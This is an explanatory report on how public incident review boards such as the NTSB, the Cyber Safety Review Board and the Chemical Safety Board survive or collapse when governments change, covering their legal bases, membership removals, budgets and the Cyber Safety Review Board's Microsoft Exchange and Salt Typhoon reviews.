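# How technology incident review boards survive or collapse across changes of government

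## What is an incident review board, and how can a new government end one?

An incident review board is a public body that investigates serious failures, such as a plane crash, a chemical explosion or a large computer break-in, to find the causes and recommend changes that would prevent a repeat. It does not punish anyone. The idea is oldest in aviation. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, recounted its history at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The United States created its first body for investigating civil air accidents in the 1920s, but the present one emerged only in the 1970s, after long fights over membership, size and independence. The country also has a board for chemical accidents, and it had one for cyberattacks until a new administration removed its members in January 2025. Proposals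 from 2026 would add a board for AI incidents, meaning events where an AI system caused harm or nearly did, including unauthorised actions by AI agents.

### How the NTSB works

The usual model for an incident review board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress has made it responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. It determines the probable cause of each accident, meaning the explanation the evidence best supports, and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), by September 2025 the board had investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States and issued 15,682 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients.

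When the NTSB learns of an accident, senior staff decide whether to launch an investigation. Investigators collect evidence such as wreckage, flight logs, maintenance records and interviews. Specialists then work out the sequence of events and draft a report, which either an office director approves or the board's members vote on at a public meeting. The stages overlap, and the NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. Afterwards, staff stay in touch with the recipients of recommendations and press them to act. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers transport, requires the NTSB to explain to committees in both houses of Congress why any report has taken more than two years.

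The NTSB uses outside experts as well as its own staff. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator in charge may name an outside organisation as a party to an investigation if its staff or products were involved in the accident and it can provide technical experts. A party cannot send a lawyer or anyone who represents insurers or claimants, and it can be removed for withholding information. Other federal agencies may also take part, but they do not help decide the probable cause.

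Under the same rules, an NTSB investigation is a fact-finding process with no adverse parties, and its purpose does not include assigning blame or liability. *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accident investigations from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, likewise makes preventing accidents the sole objective. In American law, *Title 49* also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. This reduces the risk for a manufacturer that lends its engineers to an investigation.

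The NTSB cannot write safety rules, ground an airline or fine a company for causing a crash. Its one penalty is a fine of up to $1,000 a day for a person who breaks certain rules about aircraft investigations. It depends on others to act on its findings, and they are often slow. Between October 2024 and September 2025 the NTSB issued 138 recommendations and closed 79 as acceptably resolved. At the end of that period, 1,143 were still open.

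This lack of force separates an incident review board from a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes rules and enforces them, though the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against enforcement by the FAA and the Coast Guard. A prosecutor looks for a crime and a culprit. If the Attorney General concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes over the lead, but the NTSB may continue its own safety inquiry. An inspector general audits a department from within, looking for waste and misconduct.

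A one-off commission, such as the one President Reagan appointed after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, can closely resemble an incident review board while it is working, but it disbands once it has reported. No one stays on to check whether its recommendations were carried out, and the next government has no board to close.

### Four things a government can take away

A standing board needs a legal basis, members, money and access to evidence, and it can fail if it lacks any of them. The legal basis is the statute, executive order or department charter that creates the board. A government can revoke it, or let it lapse if it has an expiry date.

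Removing a board's members is often easier than repealing the law that created it. The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Under the U.S. Code, the president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Lawyers have traditionally read this rule, called a removal protection, as ruling out other reasons. The White House still removed one member in 2025 and another, J. Todd Inman, in March 2026, both before their terms ended. AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed Without Explanation* (2026) covered Inman's removal. The White House later alleged misconduct, according to Transport Topics' *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*.

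A president can also disable a board by leaving seats empty. Most boards have a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to count, and the NTSB's is three. In April 2026 it had four members in its five seats, but the terms of two had expired, one at the end of 2023. The statute let them stay until their successors arrived. Without that clause, the NTSB would have had only two members, one short of a quorum.

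The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes rather than incidents, shows how quickly a board can lose its quorum. It too has five seats and needs three members to act. Early in 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its Democratic members and left a single Republican, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025). The staff or the remaining member could still publish a report on work already under way, but the board could not. A small board can also run short of members in a particular case through recusal, when members withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Herr suggested to the senators that the Cyber Safety Review Board should have substitutes with similar expertise for such cases.

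A budget request is the president's annual spending proposal, which Congress may ignore. An appropriation is money that Congress has granted by law, and a board can spend only that. The two often differ. For fiscal year 2025, the president requested $150 million for the NTSB and Congress provided $145 million, as the NTSB (2025) told legislators the following spring. For 2026, the White House requested $45 million for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites, and Congress granted $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026).

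A White House proposal to eliminate a board does not by itself close it. In April 2026 the administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, the sixth such attempt across President Trump's two terms, and Congress had agreed to none of them, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. However, in May a House subcommittee approved a bill that would cut the board's budget by more than 41 per cent. A cut that large would be hard to absorb without losing investigators, since salaries and benefits make up most of what such bodies spend (about 72 per cent at the NTSB, according to its *Draft Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026)).

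Outsiders notice a review board's need for evidence less than its other needs. The NTSB can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. If someone ignores it, the NTSB can go to a federal district court, which may punish continued refusal as contempt. Its investigators may also enter an accident site and take wreckage and records. The NTSB's access still has gaps. When an accident involves only military aircraft, the armed forces decide which information would help air safety and pass that on.

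A board without subpoena power depends on what companies and departments choose to give it, and a hostile government can stop cooperating. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not issue subpoenas. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, argued at the Senate hearing that the board should not get that power as it was then structured, because industry members could seem to be using it against competitors and officials could seem to be using it to regulate indirectly. She wanted Congress to first make the board an independent agency with full-time investigators, and then let it compel testimony.

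### Who can undo each legal basis

A board's legal basis determines who must agree to end it and what happens to it if nobody acts. The default matters because inaction is the easiest course for a new government.

| Legal basis | Who can end the board | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, by a new law that the president signs or that passes over a veto | The board continues, unless the statute sets an end date |
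| Executive order | The president, by revoking the order | The order stands, but an advisory board still needs a fresh charter every two years |
| Departmental charter | The head of the department | An advisory board normally expires after two years |

The two-year limit comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act covers most committees that the president or an agency sets up or controls to advise the federal government, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58 per cent of them and presidential directives only 3 per cent. Each committee must have a balanced membership, usually meet in public, and file a charter, the document in which a department creates an advisory board and sets its rules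 and expiry date. Committees based on a statute or executive order must file one too, and no committee can meet without a current charter.

The act gives a department a good deal of control over its advisory boards. A board can meet only if a federal official calls the meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The sponsoring agency supplies staff and support unless the founding instrument provides otherwise, so a chartered board may have no appropriation of its own for Congress to defend. A department that has lost interest in its board can let it lapse by calling no meetings until its charter expires. The act does not give a department this control over the NTSB, whose members are federal officials.

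Presidents have ended committees in bulk by targeting those that no statute required. In 1993 an executive order required agencies to terminate a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion, and in 2019 another ordered a cut of at least a third. Neither order could end a committee required by statute, because an executive order cannot override an act of Congress. President Biden revoked the 2019 order on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. A new president can revoke an executive order that established an incident review board in the same way.

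A statute protects a board's existence far better than it protects the board's members, budget or standing with the agencies whose help it needs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a statutory basis throughout.

### Abolition, dormancy and decline

Abolishing a board removes its legal basis, leaving nothing to fund or appoint anyone to. A dormant board still exists in law but has no members or no money. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was nearly dormant in early 2025, with one member and some staff. Advisory committees can also become dormant. If a committee's statute sets no end date but the committee has no approved charter, the General Services Administration, which oversees these committees, lists it as "administratively inactive", and it can do no business until its charter is approved.

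Decline is harder to spot, because nothing formal happens. The NTSB's statute was intact and its appropriation rose from $129.3 million in fiscal year 2023 to $145 million in 2025, yet its staff fell from a high of 445 in 2024 to 416 by the end of September 2025. The NTSB attributed the drop to retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and it expected to lose more people in 2026. Whether such a board is surviving depends on how many accidents it investigates, how long its reports take, and whether recipients adopt its recommendations. The NTSB's 138 recommendations in 2025 are good evidence that it was still functioning, but one year's count cannot show whether output is rising or falling.

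How a board can be revived depends on how it was weakened or ended. A president who wants a dormant board back can nominate members under the existing law, and Congress can restore its money in the next appropriation. Bringing back an abolished statutory board requires a new act. A board created by an order or a charter is as easy to recreate as it was to end, though its investigators and unfinished cases may be gone by then. A board in decline needs staff rather than a legal remedy, but the metallurgists, engineers and human-performance specialists who do this work take time to find and train.

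## How did the Cyber Safety Review Board work, and why did it collapse in January 2025?

The Cyber Safety Review Board operated under an executive order and a departmental charter, so one department head could appoint its members, dismiss them or close it. It published three reviews between 2022 and 2024. After the third, Microsoft's president publicly accepted responsibility for every problem it listed. On January 20, 2025, an acting secretary dismissed the members in a memo that did not mention the board by name. Nobody had replaced them by late November 2026.

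### Legal basis, members and money

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, in section 5 of Executive Order 14028, in response to the SolarWinds hack. In that hack, which became public in December 2020, intruders used tampered software updates to enter federal agencies. The order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a board of federal officials and private-sector experts to review "significant cyber incidents", starting with SolarWinds (govinfo). A 2016 presidential directive defines such incidents by the harm they are likely to do to national security, the economy or public confidence (Lars Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, Newsweek, 2026).

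The order gave the board no powers of its own. Biden told the Secretary to set it up under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the Secretary create advisory committees, choose their members and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to govinfo's *§ 451. Advisory committees*. Each committee ends after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing, for at most two more years at a time, according to FindLaw's *§ 451. Advisory committees*. Biden's order also left the decision to extend the board to the Secretary, unless a president directed otherwise.

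The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) limited the board to 20 standing members. Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, last signed the charter on September 21, 2023. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend civilian government networks, appointed the members. Seven federal bodies had guaranteed seats, including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA itself. The other members came from private companies and organisations. They served two-year terms without pay and were supposed to act as individuals, not for their employers. A federal official always chaired the board, with a private-sector member as deputy.

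Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of its sensitive subject matter, so it did not have to meet in public or balance its membership. The exemption made it easier to discuss classified material, but it also kept outsiders from seeing much of how CISA picked the members. Republicans in Congress later held this against the board.

The board's duties were "solely advisory". A majority of members had to vote for a report before it could go to the president, and dissenting members could attach their own. The Secretary had to pass the report on unaltered. The government treated the final report as confidential advice to the president and had to waive that protection before the report could be published. The board could not compel anyone to supply information, and it needed a company's written consent to publish that company's non-public information.

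Unlike the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board had no standing duty to investigate. It could begin a review only when the president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or CISA's director assigned one. A government that disliked the board could have left it in place and assigned it no reviews.

Congress provided $3.2 million for the board, enough for seven full-time staff and contract support, and CISA managed the money. The NTSB's appropriation for 2025 was about 45 times as large. Members had no protection against removal. A CISA employee who supervised the board's meetings could recommend at any time, at his or her own discretion, that the director remove a member. The charter ran for two years or until the Secretary ended it, whichever came first.

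### The Log4j and Lapsus$ reviews

CISA dates the board's establishment to September 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. Biden had instructed the board to begin with SolarWinds, but its first report covered a serious flaw that researchers had found in Log4j, a free logging component built into a vast number of programs. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large organisations with simple tactics.

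According to Jeff Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), the board's Log4j review recommended better reporting and threat monitoring, along with changes in how organisations think about security. Its Lapsus$ review recommended login methods that resist phishing and stronger security at phone companies. Greene led the White House team that drafted the executive order, advised the board's chair during the third review and sat on the board during the fourth.

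He now thinks the board should not have reviewed Lapsus$, because the security industry already knew the group well and had published a good deal about it, leaving a government board little to add. He calls Log4j a close call, but he would probably still review it because the flaw was so widespread and will take so long to eliminate. His test is whether the board can find out something that companies, academics and other agencies cannot, and the third review easily met it.

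### The Microsoft Exchange review

In May 2023 hackers began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators have tied it to the Chinese government. The hackers got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Their targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to China. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

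Storm-0558 got in by forging proof of identity. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that other parts of the service accept as evidence of who the user is. The provider signs each token with a secret key. The group had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let it make tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine.

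Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it was still replacing the keys for its consumer accounts by hand. It stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a large outage that year, and it had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked signatures meant that Exchange accepted it for businesses and governments too. Together, these mistakes let the hackers open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

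The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on June 15, 2023, and told the company the next day. The team had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert depended on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the attack but could not supply earlier records, so Commerce could not fully reconstruct what the hackers had done.

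Mayorkas assigned the case to the board on August 11, 2023. Twelve members, eight of them federal officials, gathered information from 20 organisations. These included the State and Commerce departments, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Microsoft's competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle. The board said Microsoft cooperated fully, providing briefings and written answers.

The board interviewed Microsoft's competitors and found that every technical control it recommended for identity systems was already in use at one or more large cloud providers. Google, for example, records the tokens it issues in a database so that it can reject any others. This was the board's strongest argument that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", because it did not rely on hindsight alone. The board also judged that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an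 overhaul".

Neither the board nor Microsoft found out how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a malicious insider to a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and was still working through them nine months later. The board did find that Microsoft had misinformed its customers about how the key was stolen. In September 2023 the company published a blog post saying that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. By November it had told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. In the meantime customers had reason to think that Microsoft understood the theft and had fixed the weakness behind it.

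Only two of the board's 25 recommendations were for Microsoft alone. The board said the company's chief executive and directors should publish a dated plan for security reforms and consider holding back new features until security had improved. It wanted all cloud providers to give customers security logs at no extra charge, and CISA to check the largest providers' practices every year and publish the results. It also proposed a new kind of emergency alert for victims, because some people had dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam. Representative Don Bacon, one of the victims, thought the company's email to him looked fraudulent.

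### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made the most urgent repairs before the board began its review. Between June 24 and July 3, 2023, it disabled the stolen key, fixed the flaw that had let consumer keys open business accounts, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It announced a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, during the review. It had also stopped charging extra for detailed logs by the time the board published its report.

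DHS published the review on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later accepted responsibility for every issue in it and said the company was acting on all the recommendations that applied to it, according to Brookings. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, directed all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the board with prompting one of the world's most valuable companies to take dramatic public action.

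But he helped to create the board, and Microsoft was also under other pressure at the time. In January 2024 the company disclosed that a group linked to Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. Four days after the review came out, Rob Joyce, a board member who had represented the NSA, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had already seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. That work must have started before the review was published. The correction to the blog post can be traced to the board most confidently, followed by Nadella's directive.

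The board had no equivalent of the NTSB staff who press recipients to carry out recommendations. Greene suggested that the board's staff do this between reviews. After January 2025, the board had no members to ask Microsoft or anyone else what they had done about its recommendations.

### The Salt Typhoon review and the January memo

Late in 2024 the board opened its fourth review, into the hacking of nine American telecommunications firms, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Investigators attributed the attacks to Salt Typhoon, another group linked to the Chinese state. MeriTalk reported that the hackers targeted Donald Trump, JD Vance and associates of Kamala Harris. According to Brookings, they also accessed a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was wiretapping. The list could have shown China which of its spies the United States had identified.

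The review began with support from both parties. In December 2024 Representative Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, spoke of bipartisan concern in Congress and said the board's members had "an immense task ahead". The intrusion they were investigating had not ended, and Green referred to the hackers' "ongoing access" to sensitive data.

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman immediately ended all current memberships of DHS advisory committees. His memo described this as part of a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first in the department's work. He said the committees would now focus solely on protecting the homeland and supporting the department's priorities. He also told outgoing members that they could reapply,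 according to CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros*. The memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* noted.

The first reports differed over whom the department had removed. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) said it had cleared out the board's non-government members, while Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) said it had dismissed the members. The difference had little practical effect. Federal members represented their agencies on the board, and some were political appointees whose jobs ended with the Biden administration. Greene left CISA the same day.

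Cost is a weak explanation for dismissing the cyber board's members. They were unpaid, and the board's $3.2 million went to staff, contracts and administration, none of which the memo cut. Two days later, a senior DHS official gave CyberScoop a more political reason, saying the department would no longer tolerate advisory committees that "push agendas" undermining its national security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. The statement included no example of such a committee.

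Nothing in the memo or the official's statement suggests that DHS dismissed the members to protect Microsoft, as some critics suspected. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, said the dismissals would give the company a "free pass". But the memo applied to every DHS advisory committee, including one on ship pilots in the Great Lakes, and by then the Microsoft review had been public for nine months. DHS has not announced any new members, though Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, feared that Trump would fill the board with loyalists.

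The dismissals also ended the Salt Typhoon review. The charter required a majority vote of members to send a report to the president, and the board's staff, unlike the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had no authority to issue one themselves. Four Democratic senators later wrote that the review was "effectively terminated" on January 20.

Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, writes in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that no other body has published an independent review in the board's place. It is not clear what happened to the evidence the board had collected. The charter barred members from using it elsewhere, so another investigator would probably have had to ask the phone companies for it again.

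### Would a statute have saved it?

The same memo removed all the members of the Aviation Security Advisory Committee, which had a much stronger legal basis than the cyber board. The government formed that committee after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner, which killed more than 250 people, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Congress later wrote the committee into law, and it advises the department on airport and airline security.

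The Aviation Security Advisory Committee was one of many. On January 29 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), sent the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, a letter with a list of 35 DHS committees and the legal basis of each. Congress had created 20 of them. Only four, including the cyber board, were based on a president's order. FEMA's National Advisory Council, which Congress set up after Hurricane Katrina, had announced ten new members and three returning ones on December 31, 2024. The agency disbanded it within a month, according to *FEMA Disbanded National Advisory Council* (2025), by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

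A statute that only required the cyber board to exist would not have kept its members in their seats, but it would have made the board harder to abolish. In March 2025 DHS issued a notice ending its discretionary advisory committees, those it had set up by choice, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The department cannot do that to a committee that Congress requires. A statute also gives critics a legal argument for refilling the seats. Peters could tell Noem that leaving some committees empty would delay work "required under law", but for the cyber board he could cite only its charter, an executive order and the importance of its work.

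The same memo removed the members of the AI Safety and Security Board, which advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Trump also revoked that board's legal basis, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the same day. He left in place the executive order on which the Cyber Safety Review Board was based.

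### The argument over the old board

Defenders of the dismissals said a new president was entitled to choose his own advisers. Mark Green pointed out that the board was meant to be impartial but that Biden's CISA director had appointed its members. He thought the new leadership should be free to appoint others, change the structure or decide that a board was the wrong way to examine hacks. Peters also wrote that every president has a right to his own advisers, but he objected to dismissing people before their replacements were ready.

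Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had served on or worked with two other DHS committees, rejected the argument in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He wrote that the dismissals contradicted the way such committees had always worked and would produce committees that told the department what Trump wanted to hear. His objection is stronger for an incident review board than for an ordinary advisory panel, because a president can reasonably want sympathetic advice on policy, but a finding about how hackers stole a key should not depend on who is president.

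Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, made a more detailed case in March 2025 for Noem to review the board's structure before reviving it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) quotes him arguing that the board could not be called independent when CISA chose its part-time members without published criteria. Companies that worked with CISA might seek favour with its director to win a seat, he wrote, and then end up investigating competitors. He also complained that the board had no clear way of choosing cases, and cited its decision to skip SolarWinds against Biden's instructions. He opposed giving it subpoena power while these problems remained.

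Garbarino is right that the board did not examine SolarWinds. Even the four Democratic senators who supported the board mistakenly listed SolarWinds among the incidents it had examined when they wrote to Noem in May 2025.

Greene agrees with much of this, although he wants the board back. He wrote that perhaps the biggest design mistake was letting companies see the board as part of CISA. The agency's director appointed the members and received their reports, and its budget paid for the staff. This did damage during Salt Typhoon, when CISA was helping phone companies deal with the hack while the board prepared to investigate it. The companies worried that whatever they told CISA would reach the board, and Greene spent his last months at the agency assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that firms were more willing to share embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence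 agencies than with CISA, whose only mission was defence.

He proposed moving the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. He also wanted the charter to state that the board has no special access to what member agencies learn while responding to an attack. A move to the White House would separate the board from CISA's incident responders but put it closer to the president, so it would not address Bellovin's concern.

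Greene's other main regret is about timing. He thinks a board should not open a review while an attack is still going on, because the people who must answer its questions are also trying to expel the hackers. JD Work, a professor at the National Defense University, made the same criticism two days after the memo, saying the board had undercut itself by investigating an active incident when its job was to review past ones. The NTSB rarely has this problem, because a plane crash ends within minutes.

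The rule would be hard to apply to espionage because, as Brookings noted, it can be difficult to tell whether an intruder is still hidden in a network. A board that waited for certainty might never start. Greene acknowledges that many cases will be unclear. A workable compromise might be to begin by interviewing only people not needed for the response, though that would slow the review.

These flaws do not explain the collapse, because Huffman's memo removed well-designed and badly designed committees alike, and he gave no reason specific to the cyber board. They may help explain why the department was in no hurry to fill the seats afterwards, since Garbarino had given it a respectable reason to wait. But Garbarino was asking for a better board, which the department has not produced.

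### What has happened to the board since

At first DHS said the board would return. Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, told senators in February 2025 that the department planned to reinstate it "at the right time", according to MeriTalk. In late May, Senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin wrote to Noem that she had had more than four months to do so. In the letter, published by Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), they also noted that Trump's intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had cited the Microsoft review at a Senate hearing in March.

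Section 5 of Executive Order 14028 was still in force in September 2025. Greene took this as a hopeful sign, because the administration had repealed other cyber-related orders but kept this one. No revocation has been reported since, and in November 2026 Hanson described the board as vacant, not abolished.

The board's charter was due to expire on September 21, 2025, two years after Mayorkas signed it and five days after Greene's article appeared. The Secretary could have extended it in writing, but no extension is publicly known. Unless it was extended, the board no longer exists in law, and all that remains is an order requiring the Secretary to have one. If it was extended, the board still exists but is dormant.

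In November 2026, with the board vacant, several large failures occurred within six days. Microsoft's email service broke down for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide, a software fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified network went offline. Officials did not tie any of them to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and the aviation agency investigated alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites involved. No federal agency published an account covering all the failures.

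A working board might not have done so either. The definition of a significant incident does not require an attacker, but all three of the board's finished reviews dealt with hacking or with a flaw that hackers could exploit. Robert Silvers, who chaired the board under Biden, told Newsweek that the need for independent reviews had only grown.

The government could restart the board without Congress, because section 871 lets a Secretary sign a new charter and appoint members directly. But the offices that would normally do this work are short of leaders. Rosenzweig wrote on November 20 that CISA, whose director used to appoint the members, had been without a leader since January 2025, and that the White House had no National Cyber Director. Rather than keep waiting for the department, some lawmakers introduced bills in autumn 2026 to create a successor by statute.

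## Why has the Chemical Safety Board survived repeated attempts to close it?

The Chemical Safety Board has outlasted six White House proposals to close it because Congress created it by statute and sets its budget every year. The board costs about $14 million a year and issues no fines, and fatal accidents keep giving members of Congress a reason to defend it. But Congress cannot nominate the board's members, and vacancies have hurt the board more than any budget proposal has. In December 2026 only two of its five seats are filled, and both members' terms are due to end in February 2027.

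### A statute without money

Congress established the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The board investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial property damage. It recommends changes to companies, industry organisations, unions and regulators. Like the NTSB, it cannot issue citations or fines.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board did not start work until 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It was in effect dormant for its first seven years because Congress did not fund its operations until fiscal year 1998. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration preferred to leave chemical accidents to two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces pollution law, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. The White House's main argument against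 the board today, that the EPA and OSHA already do its job, predates the board's first investigation.

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for fixed five-year terms. The Clean Air Act requires members to have technical qualifications and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction. The chair runs the agency day to day, but the full board makes major budget decisions and approves investigation reports, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Current CSB Board Members*.

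### Six closure proposals

President Trump proposed closing the board every year of his first term, but Congress funded it each time, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. Funding continued under President Biden and was $14.4 million in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Trump proposed closing the board again after he returned to office.

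| Fiscal year | White House request | Response in Congress | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Closure each year | No spending bill adopted the request | Funding each year |
| 2026 | Closure | House committee $8.2 million, Senate committee $14.4 million | $14 million |
| 2027 | $0 | House committee $14 million, after a draft with about $8 million | Stopgap at the 2026 level until December 11, 2026 |

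The White House Office of Management and Budget published the 2026 proposal on May 30, 2025. *Trump revives efforts to kill Chemical Safety Board* (Borst, 2025) reported that, under the proposal, the board would be "permanently cancelled" by the end of September 2026. The office's stated reasons were fiscal responsibility and a wish to redefine the role of the federal government, neither of which is a complaint about the board's work.

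The House and Senate then disagreed over the board's budget, though neither proposed closing it. On July 22 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 28 to approve about $8.2 million, according to Safety+Health's *House committee approves bill with Chemical Safety Board funding*. Two days later the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 2 to keep the existing $14.4 million. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, found no criticism of the board in the House committee's report and interpreted the cut as part of a general effort to reduce spending.

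That reading is plausible, but it does not explain why the House chose a cut of 43 per cent. Mike Simpson, the Idaho Republican who chairs the subcommittee responsible, proposed almost the same amount again in 2026 and defended the wider bill as making "fiscally responsible reductions". That bill cut the EPA by 20 per cent and, in its first draft, the Chemical Safety Board by about 40 per cent. Simpson's office did not answer reporters who asked about the board, according to a news story on ArcaMax.

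Fiscal year 2026 began on October 1, 2025, with no spending law in place. The board was among the agencies that went without appropriations for 43 days, until a stopgap law restored funding at the previous year's level (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The final bill, which included funding for the board, passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed it on January 23, 2026.

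The president had little practical choice but to sign. The same bill funded the EPA and the departments of Commerce, Energy, Interior and Justice, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). He could have blocked the board's $14 million only by vetoing the whole bill. For the same reason, the lopsided votes are weak evidence of support for the board itself. The Senate committee's decision to hold its budget level is better evidence, because the senators had a White House request to close the board and could have compromised with the House.

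King & Spalding, a law firm that represents companies in chemical cases, also listed the conditions Congress attached, as Congress had done in recent years. The board may have no more than three career senior executives, and the EPA's inspector general must serve as the board's inspector general.

For fiscal year 2027, the board had to publish a budget request for its own elimination. The request contains little more than a paragraph on the board's history and a sentence proposing $0 as part of a plan "to streamline functions across government". The House subcommittee's draft bill provided $8 million, $6 million less than the year before, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A week before the full committee voted on the bill, the board opened an investigation into a fatal accident in a committee member's district.

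### The Longview tank failure

On May 26, 2026, a storage tank burst at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington. It released about 900,000 gallons (3.4 million litres) of white liquor, the caustic solution that mills use to turn wood chips into pulp, at about 93°C. The liquid flooded a courtyard and nearby buildings where employees had gathered for morning meetings. Eleven people died and three were seriously injured. It was probably the state's deadliest workplace accident in nearly a century, according to *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding* (Dake, 2026).

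The board announced an investigation the next day and sent a team. Its investigations usually take six to 18 months, but it was funded only through the end of September. Sherwood (2026) pointed out that weekend, in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, that the board might have to stop before it finished if Congress accepted Trump's budget.

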